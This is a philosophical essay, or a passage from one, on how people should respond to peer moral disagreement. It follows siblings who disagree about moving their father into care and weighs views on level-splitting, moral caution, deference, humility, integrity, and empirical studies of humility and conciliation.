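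Kraay thinks a different objection is the strongest. If Jack stands firm in order to help palaeontology, he seems to need some grounds for expecting that it will help. Such grounds are very hard to have, because the effects depend on how everyone else in the field responds. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis had his students wash their hands before delivering babies, and held out against serious and sustained disagreement from other doctors. Medicine gained enormously, but other people who hold out lead their colleagues astray. Kraay answers that requiring people to predict such things is too demanding. That may be so, but if Jack has no idea whether his persistence will help, it is hard to see how the benefits could justify it.

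Elgin's proposal fits Anna less well than it fits Jack. Elgin's kind of acceptance is a policy for cases "where our interests are cognitive", meaning that we want to find something out. Anna wants her father to be safe and not too unhappy. If some families choose care and others don't, everyone may eventually learn more about which works better, but that is a poor reason to move a frightened man out of his house. Accepting that care is right also wouldn't change the expected costs. If Anna's credence is 0.5, acting as though care were right still has an expected cost of 5, compared with 3 for leaving him at home.

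### Keeping the belief and doubting the evidence

Another approach is what philosophers call "level-splitting", which means believing something while also believing that your evidence doesn't support it. Anna could concede to Ben that nothing she knows about her father supports the view that he should go into care, but still think that he should.

It sounds incoherent to hold a belief while doubting that the evidence supports it. Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks that anyone who should suspend judgment about what her evidence supports should also suspend judgment about the claim itself. Sophie Horowitz objects that if Anna's evidence doesn't support her verdict, she would have to think she had reached the truth by luck. Horowitz adds that if Anna can see that one of her beliefs lacks support, she should change it rather than conclude that her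 evidence is misleading. Christensen, who otherwise favors conciliation, argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that it is sometimes rational to believe something while believing that it isn't rational to do so, though he agrees that such beliefs are typically irrational.

Turnbull and Sampson offer a milder version in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*. They imagine two friends, Peyton and Brenna, who respect each other's moral reasoning. Peyton thinks eating animals is wrong. Brenna thinks it is permissible, partly because their culture accepts it, which Peyton considers irrelevant. Turnbull and Sampson suggest that Peyton can believe both that eating animals is wrong and that the relevant considerations *as Brenna understands them* don't support this. Since Peyton still thinks her own considerations support her belief, she doesn't have to attribute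 it to luck, and she has no unsupported belief to change.

This avoids Horowitz's objections but concedes little. Someone with no doubts could say the same, just as an atheist can agree that God exists if scripture is infallible. Anna can say that their father should stay at home if the promise matters as much as Ben thinks it does, but she could have said so before she knew that Ben disagreed, and it leaves open how likely she is to be wrong.

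Turnbull and Sampson also assume without argument that Peyton may keep her belief. They take the conditions for keeping it from Jennifer Lackey, who thinks that people may do so if they began with a very high degree of justified confidence and know something relevant about themselves that they don't know about the other person. For instance, Peyton might know that she isn't depressed or suffering side effects from medication, but not know this about Brenna. Anna's credence of 0.8 probably isn't high enough, and she knows Ben too well to suspect that he has a problem of that kind.

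In *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*, Jackson thinks that beliefs and credences are separate states of mind, and that disagreement should change our credences but not our beliefs. Credences suit this because they can change by small amounts. If a peer is slightly less reliable than you are, you can move your credence slightly less far towards hers, whereas you can only keep a belief, drop it or adopt its opposite. Anna and Ben could therefore both move to a credence of 0.5 while Anna still believed that her father should go into care and Ben still believed the opposite.

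The obvious problem is that if one person after another disagrees with Anna, her credence could fall to 0.00001, and it would be very odd for her to still believe the claim. Jackson says there may be a minimum credence for rational belief, perhaps around 0.5 or lower, or there may be none. She also considers limiting her proposal to beliefs that are central to people's lives, so that it wouldn't require anyone to keep believing that everyone owes $43.

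If Jackson is right, both siblings could keep their verdicts, which is what Gowans wants. But it isn't clear how those verdicts would affect their decision. If people should act on their credences, both siblings should now keep their father at home, and Anna's belief that he should go into care would make no difference to him. If she acted on her belief instead, she would be choosing the option she expected to turn out worse.

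### What a commitment adds

A belief or a plan may be worth keeping because someone is already committed to it. Suppose, as in Buchak's simple model in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement*, that a true belief is worth 1, a false belief 0, and having no opinion 0.75. You should then believe a claim only if your credence in it is above 0.75. Suppose you begin at 0.9, commit to the belief, and later meet a peer whose disagreement lowers your credence to 0.5. The belief is now worth only 0.5 on average, so you would do better to have no opinion. But if the claim is true, sticking with it may bring further benefits. A moral philosopher who commits to consequentialism, for example, can spend years working out what it implies instead of reopening the question every month. If those benefits are worth another 0.6, keeping the belief is worth half of 1.6, or 0.8. That is more than the 0.75 for having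 no opinion, so you should keep the belief.

On this view, disagreement can shift the evidence so far that nobody new to the question should adopt a belief, without requiring those who already hold it to give it up. But Buchak thinks that a person should let a belief go if the evidence against it keeps mounting, because "commitments are not usually vows". She also notes a difficulty with this example, because the benefits are so large that, for many starting credences, committing to *either* side would be better than having no opinion.

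Buchak's argument seems more convincing for plans than for beliefs. In an earlier paper, *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, Buchak (2017) argues that a commitment to act on a claim allows people to carry out long, risky projects they might otherwise abandon. Such a commitment can make sense for Anna even if she isn't sure that care is right. Suppose her father has been in the care home for three weeks and is beginning to settle when she learns that Ben disagrees. Moving him back would upset him again, which adds 3 to the cost of taking him home. If her credence drops to 0.5, leaving him where he is has an expected cost of 5, and taking him home has an expected cost of 6. She should leave him there, although she shouldn't have moved him if her credence had been 0.5 at the start.

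If Anna had instead turned down a place at the care home and spent the money on making the house safer, she would have a similar reason to carry on with that. So a commitment may explain why she should stick to her decision, but it gives her no reason to think the decision was right.

### Avoiding the disputed act

Matheson proposes a principle of moral caution that is almost the reverse of Elgin's acceptance, since it can rule out acting on a moral belief that someone still holds. According to the principle, you shouldn't do something if you ought to believe that it is seriously wrong, or at least suspend judgment about whether it is, and you know that refraining wouldn't be wrong.

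*Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* illustrates this with Vlad, who is crushing old cars at a junkyard. His friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next one, but another friend, Marco, is quite sure she hasn't. Vlad doesn't know whom to believe, and nothing bad will happen if he waits. It would plainly be wrong for him to crush the car before looking inside, even if it turns out to be empty.

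Vlad is unsure about a fact, but in another example from the same paper the uncertainty is purely moral. Trina had such a bad trip that the airline refunded her return fare. She wonders whether she may still claim the fare from her employer, since the airline meant the refund as compensation. She and her friend Lesley agree about everything that happened but disagree about whether she may claim it. If Trina ought to suspend judgment, then under the principle she should not submit the receipt, because she knows that there is nothing wrong with not claiming the fare.

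The principle is much less help to Anna. If she thinks it would be wrong to leave their father in danger, and Ben thinks it would be wrong to move him, neither option is one they both know to be permissible. Matheson says the principle doesn't apply in such cases.

It might apply if Anna's verdict were weaker. Suppose she thinks care would be better for their father but agrees that keeping him at home is permissible, while Ben thinks moving him would be seriously wrong. If she ought to suspend judgment about whether Ben is right, she shouldn't move him. The principle then favours whoever condemns the other option more strongly. The threshold calculation doesn't have this effect, because it also counts what their father would lose by staying.

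A more serious objection is that caution can give too much power to bad moral opinions. Suppose a man lives in a society whose moral experts are evenly divided about whether interracial marriage is seriously wrong, and he has no good reason to distrust them. Everyone agrees that he may stay single. The principle seems to imply that he would act wrongly by marrying the woman he loves. We could accept this as a sad effect of living among confused people, or weaken the principle so that it applies only when refraining has no significant moral drawback. The weaker version lets the man marry, but it would also rarely apply to Anna, since leaving her father at risk of another fall is a significant drawback.

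Brian Weatherson objects to caution of this kind on different grounds. He thinks good people act for the sake of the things that make actions right, such as a parent's safety, and not just to avoid doing wrong. Matheson replies that taking a serious and unnecessary moral risk may itself be part of what makes an action wrong. That seems plausible for Trina, who could avoid the risk by giving up a little money, but Anna can't avoid it by giving up anything.

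Cosker-Rowland discusses a stronger principle, on which an act is impermissible if you aren't justified in believing that it is permissible. In the supporting example, a police officer called Penny shouldn't fire at a target on a shooting range because she has no good reason to believe that the area behind it is clear of cleaners. But Penny can put down her gun, whereas Anna must either move her father or not. If Ben's disagreement left Anna unjustified in believing that either choice was permissible, the stronger principle would imply that she would act wrongly whatever she did. More plausibly, when every option is in doubt, she should choose the one that is least bad in expectation.

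### Deciding alone and deciding together

When Anna alone has authority, Ben's disagreement can affect her decision by changing her confidence. She may also owe him a hearing and an explanation, but she doesn't have to give him half of what he wants. If she has good reason to keep her confidence at 0.8, she should move their father. Hiring a night carer just to please Ben would put his feelings ahead of their father's needs.

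When they have to decide together, Ben's verdict also matters because Anna can't act without his agreement. Suppose neither revises, so she stays at 0.8 and he stays at 0.2. For Anna, moving their father has an expected loss of 2, hiring a night carer 2.5 and leaving him as he is 4.8. For Ben, leaving him has an expected loss of 1.2, the carer 2.5 and moving him 8. The carer is the second choice for both, and if they hire one, each can still think the other is wrong.

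Not every compromise is like this. If their father spent half of each week in care, he might be so confused that both of them would rather leave him at home. A compromise can be the worst option, and two people who are each confident in their own verdict may see this more easily than someone who just wants them to agree on one.

If no compromise is acceptable, they could use a fair procedure, such as tossing a coin or agreeing in advance to do whatever their aunt or the doctor recommends. By Anna's estimates, a coin toss between care and home has an expected loss of 3.4, which is better than the 4.8 she expects from a deadlock. By Ben's estimates, the toss has an expected loss of 4.6, while a deadlock has a loss of only 1.2 because it leaves their father where Ben wants him. So Ben gains nothing by agreeing to a toss. If he has a reason to agree, it is that he and Anna are equally responsible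 for their father, and it isn't fair for him to get his way every time they fail to agree.

They can use a procedure of this kind to decide what to do without deciding who is right. Similarly, Elgin points out that jurors in a criminal trial need to reach a single conclusion for practical reasons, even when their disagreement is reasonable. Anna could say "care would be best for him" and also "we should do what we agreed", and Ben could accept the second statement while rejecting the first.

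She might reasonably refuse to let a coin decide if she thought another fall would probably kill their father. Ben might refuse too, if he thought breaking the promise would be a betrayal that no procedure could excuse. They could still agree on something smaller, such as hiring the carer for three months and meeting again after that, or sooner if their father falls.

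## Whether good character calls for standing firm or yielding

Anna and Ben could agree to hire a night carer while each remained completely sure that the other was wrong. Some people would admire them for sticking to their convictions, while others would think them too proud to admit that they might be mistaken. A requirement of good character that people make up their own minds about morality might explain why virtuous people can stand firm. But if good character requires people to become less confident when a peer disagrees, Gowans can't describe two people who stand firm as fully virtuous.

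### Making one's own judgment

People rely on each other for most of what they know. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, gives the example of being told that it is raining. Believing this seems just as good as looking out the window. But some philosophers think it is bad to believe that eating meat is wrong just because someone says so. They object to moral deference, holding a moral belief because another person holds it. If Anna shouldn't take her moral beliefs from Ben, perhaps she shouldn't let his disagreement affect them either.

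In *In Defense of Anarchism*, Robert Paul Wolff argued that responsible people have to make moral decisions for themselves. They may do what someone else tells them, but not because that person told them to. In a passage that Nguyen quotes, Wolff says that we may learn about our obligations from other people only as mathematicians learn from each other. A mathematician follows a colleague's proof and sees for herself that it is valid, rather than simply trusting him the way people trust an explorer who describes places they haven't seen.

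On Wolff's view, Anna may adopt any of Ben's arguments that convince her, but his disagreement alone shouldn't count. This would help Gowans more than the argument from role does because it covers both siblings, since Ben is responsible for his own moral opinions even when the decision is Anna's.

Philip Nickel distrusts moral deference for a different reason. He thinks acting well involves understanding why an action is right. In one of his examples, a heroin addict asks a friend for money. The friend promises to lend it once the addict has sorted his life out, and explains that his own mother told him to say this. However wise the mother is, her son hasn't given a satisfactory reason. Nickel also imagines a woman whose parents used punishment to train her to return whatever she borrowed. She still does, but only because she feels compelled by her training. She does what a good person would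 do without recognising why it is good.

Understanding also has practical value. If Anna moved her father only because the doctor recommended it, and a new drug then stopped him from wandering at night, she wouldn't know whether the recommendation still applied. Someone who understood the reasons for it could work this out.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses several possible objections to trusting other people about morality, including that it may damage your character and that you should use your own moral understanding instead. On Hills's account, to understand why lying is wrong, you have to believe that it is wrong, know the reason, be able to explain that reason in your own words, and be able to reach the right conclusions about similar cases. A woman who relies only on her pastor's word that lying is wrong may be unable to do the last two, even if the pastor is reliable and she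 therefore knows that it is wrong.

Hills extends the argument to disagreement by distinguishing between evidence that could explain why a moral claim is true and evidence that couldn't. The father's fear of strange places could explain why he should stay at home, but Ben's belief that the father should stay couldn't. Hills accepts that other people's beliefs can be significant evidence, but she thinks that people who want to understand morality shouldn't revise their moral beliefs in response to this second kind. If they do, their beliefs and actions will no longer rest on the right reasons.

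*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, briefly replies to Hills that relying on other people may often be less than ideal without being bad. The post accepts that understanding is more closely connected with virtue than knowledge is, and that other people's word can give us only knowledge. But it doesn't follow that we would understand more by ignoring reliable people. Anna wouldn't understand her father's situation any better if she pretended not to know what Ben thought.

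### Checking one's thinking against other people's

Nguyen accepts Wolff's strict demand for the sake of argument and tries to show that Anna can meet it while becoming less confident. He starts with the kind of person Wolff criticises, a soldier who obeys orders without asking whether they are right. It is hard to say how this soldier differs from someone who follows another person harmlessly. When two cars travel together through unfamiliar country, the second driver may turn whenever the first does, without knowing why. A man may let his girlfriend blindfold him on his birthday and lead him out of the house without saying where they are going.

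Nguyen thinks the difference is that these people still decide whether to go along. If the first driver runs a red light, the second has to choose whether to do the same, and he can't excuse himself by saying he was only following. The soldier tries to hand over this responsibility. So Wolff should object only to letting someone else decide for you, and you can learn a great deal from others without doing that.

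Nguyen then distinguishes two ways of using someone's moral opinion. Students who have to do their own homework can't copy a classmate's answer, but they can compare answers and become less sure of their own if the two differ. Similarly, Anna would be deferring to Ben if she adopted his verdict because it was his, but she can instead treat his disagreement as a sign that her own thinking may have gone wrong. She then learns something about how reliable her judgment is, without accepting a moral rule on his authority.

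Nguyen gives the example of someone who thinks eating meat is permissible but has a friend, whose moral thinking he respects, who believes it is wrong. He considers her argument and rejects it. Her disagreement still gives him a moderate reason to suspect that he has made a mistake, so he becomes less confident. He hasn't adopted her belief, and he can explain both why he thinks eating meat is permissible and why he hesitates. Unlike the unthinking soldier, who has stopped reasoning, he has reasoned about the question and then checked his reasoning.

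This also answers Nickel, since someone who checks her judgment in this way understands both her moral reasons and her reasons for doubt. Nguyen even thinks Nickel's argument supports paying attention to disagreement. Nickel values understanding because it helps people act rightly, and he allows exceptions when deferring would help more. For instance, a man who knows he is insensitive to the difficulties women face at work may sometimes rely on someone more perceptive. If people should develop their understanding to avoid moral mistakes, they should presumably also look for signs that they have made one. Nguyen suggests they may have a duty to seek out people who disagree. Anna might then have to ask Ben for his verdict before making up her mind, even when she alone has authority.

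One could object that Anna can't learn about her own reliability from Ben without making a moral judgment. His disagreement matters only if he is a good judge of what people owe their parents, and it is hard to see how she could assess that without moral beliefs of her own. But Wolff allows her to use her own moral beliefs, as long as she doesn't let someone else's replace them. If she has decided for herself that Ben judges such things well, she can take his disagreement seriously without surrendering her autonomy.

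Anna might still seem cold if she asks how reliable she is when she feels strongly that her father is in danger. Marušić and White worry that this kind of reasoning alienates people from their own judgments. Nguyen agrees there is a conflict, but he places it within the person. He says he tends to fall in love with sadistic narcissists, which his friends notice long before he does. Nobody else can decide whom he loves, but he also wants to love well, so he has his own reason to listen when they warn him. Anna similarly wants her verdict both to express what she cares about and to be right. If she becomes less sure because of Ben, she is acting on her own wish to be right.

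Nguyen concludes that certain moral disagreements should make us doubt our judgments "to some degree". He doesn't defend the equal weight view, and Anna could accept his argument, lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.7, and keep her verdict. But his argument does show that she can't refuse to revise just because her moral judgments have to be her own.

### What doubts about deference support

In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz reaches a similar conclusion by separating three responses Anna could make to Ben. She could still believe that their father should go into care, but less confidently. She could suspend judgment. Or she could adopt Ben's belief because he holds it. Only the last of these is moral deference, so an objection to deference doesn't automatically apply to the others.

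To test Hills's argument, Fritz imagines two people, Ephraim and Wanda. Both form their moral beliefs by thinking carefully about the reasons that would explain why those beliefs were true. Wanda also follows a rule of minimal humility. If she learns that the vast majority of people who have spent longer than she has on a question disagree with her, she becomes slightly less confident, unless that would require her to suspend judgment. Hills wants people to ignore this kind of evidence, yet Wanda can still explain her beliefs in her own words, apply them to new cases and act for the right reasons. Fritz sees no way in which she understands morality less well than Ephraim.

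Suspending judgment is a bigger threat to understanding. On Hills's account, Anna can't understand why her father should go into care unless she believes that he should. But people often have to suspend judgment for reasons unrelated to disagreement. If Anna suspended judgment while waiting for the doctor's assessment, nobody would accuse her of caring too little about understanding. Fritz argues that Hills can't accept suspending judgment in cases like this but object to it when the cause is someone else's opinion. The example of Wanda showed that responding to other people's opinions doesn't in itself interfere with understanding.

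Fritz adds that people who want to understand morality also need to avoid only seeming to understand it. Anna can explain in her own words why her father should go into care, and she can apply the same reasoning to other families. Ben can do the same for the opposite conclusion. If one of them is wrong, that person can fluently explain a false conclusion. This would feel just like understanding, so Ben's disagreement may be the best sign Anna has that she only seems to understand.

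Robert Howell objects to moral deference because it can disrupt the way a virtuous person's feelings, motives and beliefs fit together. Someone who takes a single moral belief from another person may lack the feelings that normally go with it. She may also fail to notice that it conflicts with her other beliefs, and act unpredictably as a result. Fritz replies that becoming less confident doesn't have these effects, because it weakens a commitment Anna already has without adding one that doesn't fit.

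Howell also thinks that people develop virtue better by reflecting for themselves than by deferring. Fritz answers that reflection often can't replace revising in response to disagreement. If a friend's opinion should make you 20 per cent less confident, it would be strange to look for a moral argument that justified exactly the same reduction, and there is no reason to think one exists.

However, the line between doubting one's own verdict and adopting someone else's may not always be clear. When Anna, Ben and their aunt are each right nine times in ten, Ben's disagreement lowers Anna's credence that her father should go into care from 0.9 to 0.5. If their aunt then independently sides with Ben, it should drop to 0.1. Other people's opinions have then raised Anna's credence that he should stay at home to 0.9, although none of their arguments has convinced her.

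Fritz suggests a way to accept this and still object to deference. Disagreement might determine how confident Anna should be, while stricter standards determine when she can form an outright moral belief. She could then think it likely that her father should stay at home, but not fully believe it until she understood why. In any case, when only one peer disagrees, the equal weight view moves her confidence no further than 0.5, and at that point she has no reason to adopt Ben's verdict.

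Hills might still worry that Anna can't act for the right reasons if Ben's opinion has influenced her. But if Anna leaves her father at home because she is no longer sure enough to risk uprooting him, she is acting out of concern for him. Ben's opinion has affected how large she thinks the risk is, as a doctor's opinion might.

### Humility and arrogance

Conciliationists often present their view as the humble one. Callahan (2025), in *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded*, quotes Christensen's remark that keeping a belief when a peer disagrees "can seem dogmatic". Christensen connects revising with modesty, and Feldman connects giving up a disputed belief with humility. If Anna stays as sure as before, with no independent reason to think the mistake is Ben's, she seems to trust her own judgment more than it deserves, as we might expect an arrogant person to do.

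Duncan Pritchard rejects this argument because he thinks it relies on the wrong account of humility. One common account says that humble people underrate themselves, but it would be odd for an intellectual virtue to require people to be wrong about their own abilities. Another says that humble people judge their abilities accurately and acknowledge their limitations. Pritchard objects that someone could do this and still be arrogant. A brilliant person could know exactly how fallible she was, but also know that she was much less fallible than everyone around her, and treat them all with contempt.

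Pritchard thinks humility is mainly a matter of how we treat other people and their ideas. A humble person listens, reconsiders her evidence, discusses the question respectfully and is ready to change her mind if the evidence warrants it. She does this because she respects others and cares about the truth. Pritchard argues that she can do all this and end up as confident as before. He limits his claim to beliefs that people have thought about and can give reasons for, which include Anna's.

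There is some evidence that humility affects how people behave in disputes. *Intellectual Humility is Reliably Associated with Constructive Responses to Conflict* covers behavior such as working together on a problem and talking without hostility. Anna could do both with Ben and still be 90% confident that he was wrong.

Pritchard's reply shows that she can stand firm without being arrogant, but not that standing firm is reasonable. On his account, a humble person changes her mind when the evidence calls for it, and conciliationists think that a peer's disagreement is such evidence. If they are right, a humble person who recognised this would become less confident, but she wouldn't have to if they are wrong. We can't settle whether they are right by asking what humility requires, because that depends on how strong the disagreement is as evidence.

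Callahan argues that being overconfident or stubborn is neither necessary nor sufficient for arrogance. In one of her examples, a gambler called Jim is convinced that the roulette wheel must come up black because it hasn't done so for a long time. When someone explains his mistake, he doesn't change his mind, perhaps because he is drunk, tired or unable to follow the explanation. He is irrational, but his confidence has nothing to do with feeling superior. Callahan also admits that she might be slow to believe that her friend Madeline was stealing from a grocery store, because she would be reluctant to think badly of Madeline, whatever she thought of the accuser.

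Other people hold on to a belief because they can't keep reopening every question. Callahan cites Richard Holton's view that it may be rational not to reconsider a belief when a peer disagrees, even if reconsidering would rationally lead you to revise it. Someone who does this may be missing something, but she may just be trying to get on with her life. If Anna has spent months worrying about her father and can't face going through it all again, she may stand firm out of exhaustion, without thinking she is wiser than Ben.

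Callahan's other examples are of people who change their minds arrogantly. Sam has always believed fluoride is good for teeth. She finds obscure discussions online, decides the government has promoted fluoride for a sinister purpose, and enjoys having worked this out for herself. Gio, who grew up in a nonreligious family, becomes a Christian at college because he wants to stand out, and is soon sure that he has seen through everything he learned as a child. Both gave up their old beliefs because the new ones made them feel special, though the ease with which they did so might look like open-mindedness.

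According to Callahan, arrogant people overrate themselves, and their concern for their own importance distracts them from what they should be thinking about. Someone at a lecture may be so busy composing a brilliant question that she stops listening to the speaker. People distracted like this may cling to a belief because they would look foolish if it were false. They may also drop a belief they have never thought much about, because seeing through it makes them look clever.

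This suggests that we can't tell whether Anna is arrogant just from how far she revises. She might refuse to reconsider because she has told the whole family that her father must move and can't bear to back down, or she might announce that Ben has changed her mind because she enjoys being the reasonable one. In either case she would be thinking about herself when she should be thinking about her father. Someone who wasn't distracted like this could still get the answer wrong. Jim, for example, isn't arrogant, but he has no good reason to bet on black.

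Callahan also thinks we should hold some beliefs firmly, such as that all people are morally equal. If humility meant being ready to revise any belief, it could be dangerous. But Anna's verdict about her father is a judgment about a hard case, and she could become less sure of it without doubting anything so basic.

### Courage and integrity

Giving way can be a fault too. Philip Pettit thinks revising one's beliefs would in many cases be "objectionably self-abasing", and Kelly and Elga have raised similar worries about cowardice and spinelessness. We tend to admire people who defend their beliefs when everyone else disagrees, and we think less of those who change their minds to avoid an argument.

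But courage is a response to danger or pressure, and a disagreement can provide evidence without involving either. Suppose a juror thinks the defendant is innocent and the other eleven want to convict. If they are impatient to go home and start to mock her, their impatience gives her no reason to think the defendant is guilty, and she needs courage to hold out. If they have weighed the evidence as carefully as she has, their opinion may give her such a reason. She would not then be a coward for becoming less sure, and she might need courage to admit it after arguing so hard for an acquittal.

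Webber (2022), in *Integrity as the Goal of Character Education*, similarly distinguishes integrity from arrogance and stubbornness. He argues that integrity comes from a concern for ethical accuracy, which means trying to be right about how to live well. He thinks people are mistaken when they equate integrity with acting on one's own convictions whatever anyone else thinks, because someone who takes no notice of other people's reasoning is arrogant or merely stubborn.

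People who care about ethical accuracy have reason to respect their existing commitments. These commitments preserve the results of earlier thinking, and working everything out again whenever someone objected would be wasteful. But people with integrity also know that their experience is limited and that they may have reasoned badly, so they explain their reasons to others, listen to the replies and sometimes ask for advice. They resist pressure that comes without reasons but reconsider when someone gives them a good reason. Webber points out that changing one's mind can take great integrity, especially if it means admitting that one has acted wrongly.

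Webber applies this to Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist with a family to support who can't find work. Someone offers George a well-paid job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research diligently and successfully. Williams thinks it matters most that opposition to such weapons is one of George's deepest commitments. Cheshire Calhoun thinks the issue is whether George's own judgment or other people's should govern his life. Webber replies that both wrongly separate George's integrity from the reasons other people might give him. He thinks George could show integrity by refusing the job or by accepting it, as long as he had honestly considered whether his commitment was right. Webber also thinks George could have integrity and still worry afterwards that he had chosen wrongly.

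Anna could therefore act with integrity whether she kept her verdict or gave it up. If Ben stopped speaking to her until she agreed with him, she should resist, because his silence would not be evidence about what was best for their father. If he pointed out that their father's falls had both happened in the week he started a new medicine, she should think again.

It is less clear what integrity requires of Anna once Ben has given all his reasons and they still disagree. Webber thinks that the reasoning behind other people's judgments matters more than the judgments themselves, and that people may deal quickly with considerations they have already taken into account. This may suggest that Anna can now set Ben's opinion aside. But Webber also holds that people with integrity correctly assess the strengths and limitations of their own moral reasoning. Ben is an equally good judge who has weighed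 the same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion. His disagreement is relevant to Anna's assessment of her own reasoning, even though it isn't a new argument about their father. If she aims to be accurate, she has no good reason to ignore it.

Webber's account also shows why someone can act on a decision she has come to doubt without losing integrity. If Anna moves her father although she is no longer sure she should, she can visit him every day, watch how he is coping and remain willing to bring him home. Pretending to be certain wouldn't make her more committed to his welfare, and it might make her slower to notice that the move had failed.

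### Two studies of humility and disagreement

Even if humility and courage are compatible with both standing firm and yielding, people who have these virtues might tend to favour one response. Beebe and Matheson tested this in two studies published in 2023. The first involved 200 undergraduates, with an average age of 20, at a large public university in the northeastern United States. The researchers excluded from the analysis six students who hadn't completed the questionnaires properly.

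The students read five short stories in which peers disagree. In one, two equally qualified art experts disagree about whether a painting is authentic or fake. The others were about a restaurant bill, a close horse race, sports trivia and religion. For each story, the students chose whether a person in it should keep their belief just as strongly, hold it less strongly, become agnostic or switch to the opposite belief. They also rated how far they agreed that the disagreement gave the person reason to question the reliability of their original judgment. Beebe and Matheson combined the answers into a score, with higher scores for more conciliatory responses.

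In four of the stories, the students most often chose to keep the belief but hold it less strongly. In the story about religion, they most often chose to hold it just as strongly. The students also filled in three questionnaires about intellectual humility. Those who scored higher on two of them tended to give more conciliatory answers, but overall scores on the third, which concerns how people deal with their intellectual limitations, were not connected to how conciliatory the answers were.

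One of the two questionnaires has separate parts, and only the part about openness to revising one's views was related to conciliation. The correlation was 0.31, which means that differences in one score account for about 10 per cent of the variation in the other. The parts that measured respect for other people's viewpoints and lack of overconfidence had no significant correlation with conciliation.

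The same students answered questions about courage, such as whether they would step into a dangerous domestic dispute or let intense social pressure stop them from doing the right thing. Those who favoured standing firm did not report more courage; the correlation was −0.09, which could easily be due to chance. The students also rated their grit, or perseverance in pursuing long-term goals. Grittier students tended slightly towards standing firm, with a correlation of 0.16, but they also described themselves as less open to revising their views, so their persistence may not always be a virtue.

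For their second study, Beebe and Matheson recruited 202 people in the United States through Prolific, a paid research site. Their average age was 24, and 78 per cent were women. They read the same stories, but this time rated separately whether it was all right for the person to stay just as confident and whether the person should become less confident. Conciliatory answers were again correlated with humility, though less strongly than before. They were also correlated with actively open-minded thinking, which involves looking for evidence against one's own beliefs and considering it fairly. The link between grit and standing firm did not appear again, and this study didn't measure courage.

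Beebe and Matheson take their results to favour the view that conciliation is an intellectually virtuous response. Callahan finds the correlations with humility unsurprising, because the questionnaires ask people how willing they are to change their minds, with items such as "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." We would expect people who say this about themselves to be more likely than others to recommend revising. Beebe and Matheson can reply that defenders of standing firm also believe in responding to new evidence, and that in their statistical analysis, humility and conciliation were distinct traits. But distinct traits can still be related because both involve a general readiness to change one's mind.

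The studies also relied on people's descriptions of themselves, but arrogant people may sincerely call themselves humble, and humble people may be reluctant to. Recommending that an art expert become less sure is different from becoming less sure yourself when your brother objects to a decision about your father. None of the five stories was about what someone should do, and the one about religion already produced different answers from the others, so the results may not carry over to cases like Anna's.

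The most common answer doesn't clearly count against Gowans, because two art experts who held their beliefs less strongly would still keep their verdicts.

Even much stronger correlations wouldn't show which response is rational. We would first need a reason to think that humble people are especially good at judging how much a disagreement should matter, and a questionnaire about their character can't provide one. Similarly, we wouldn't conclude that a roulette wheel was due to come up black because a survey found that humble people were more likely to think so.
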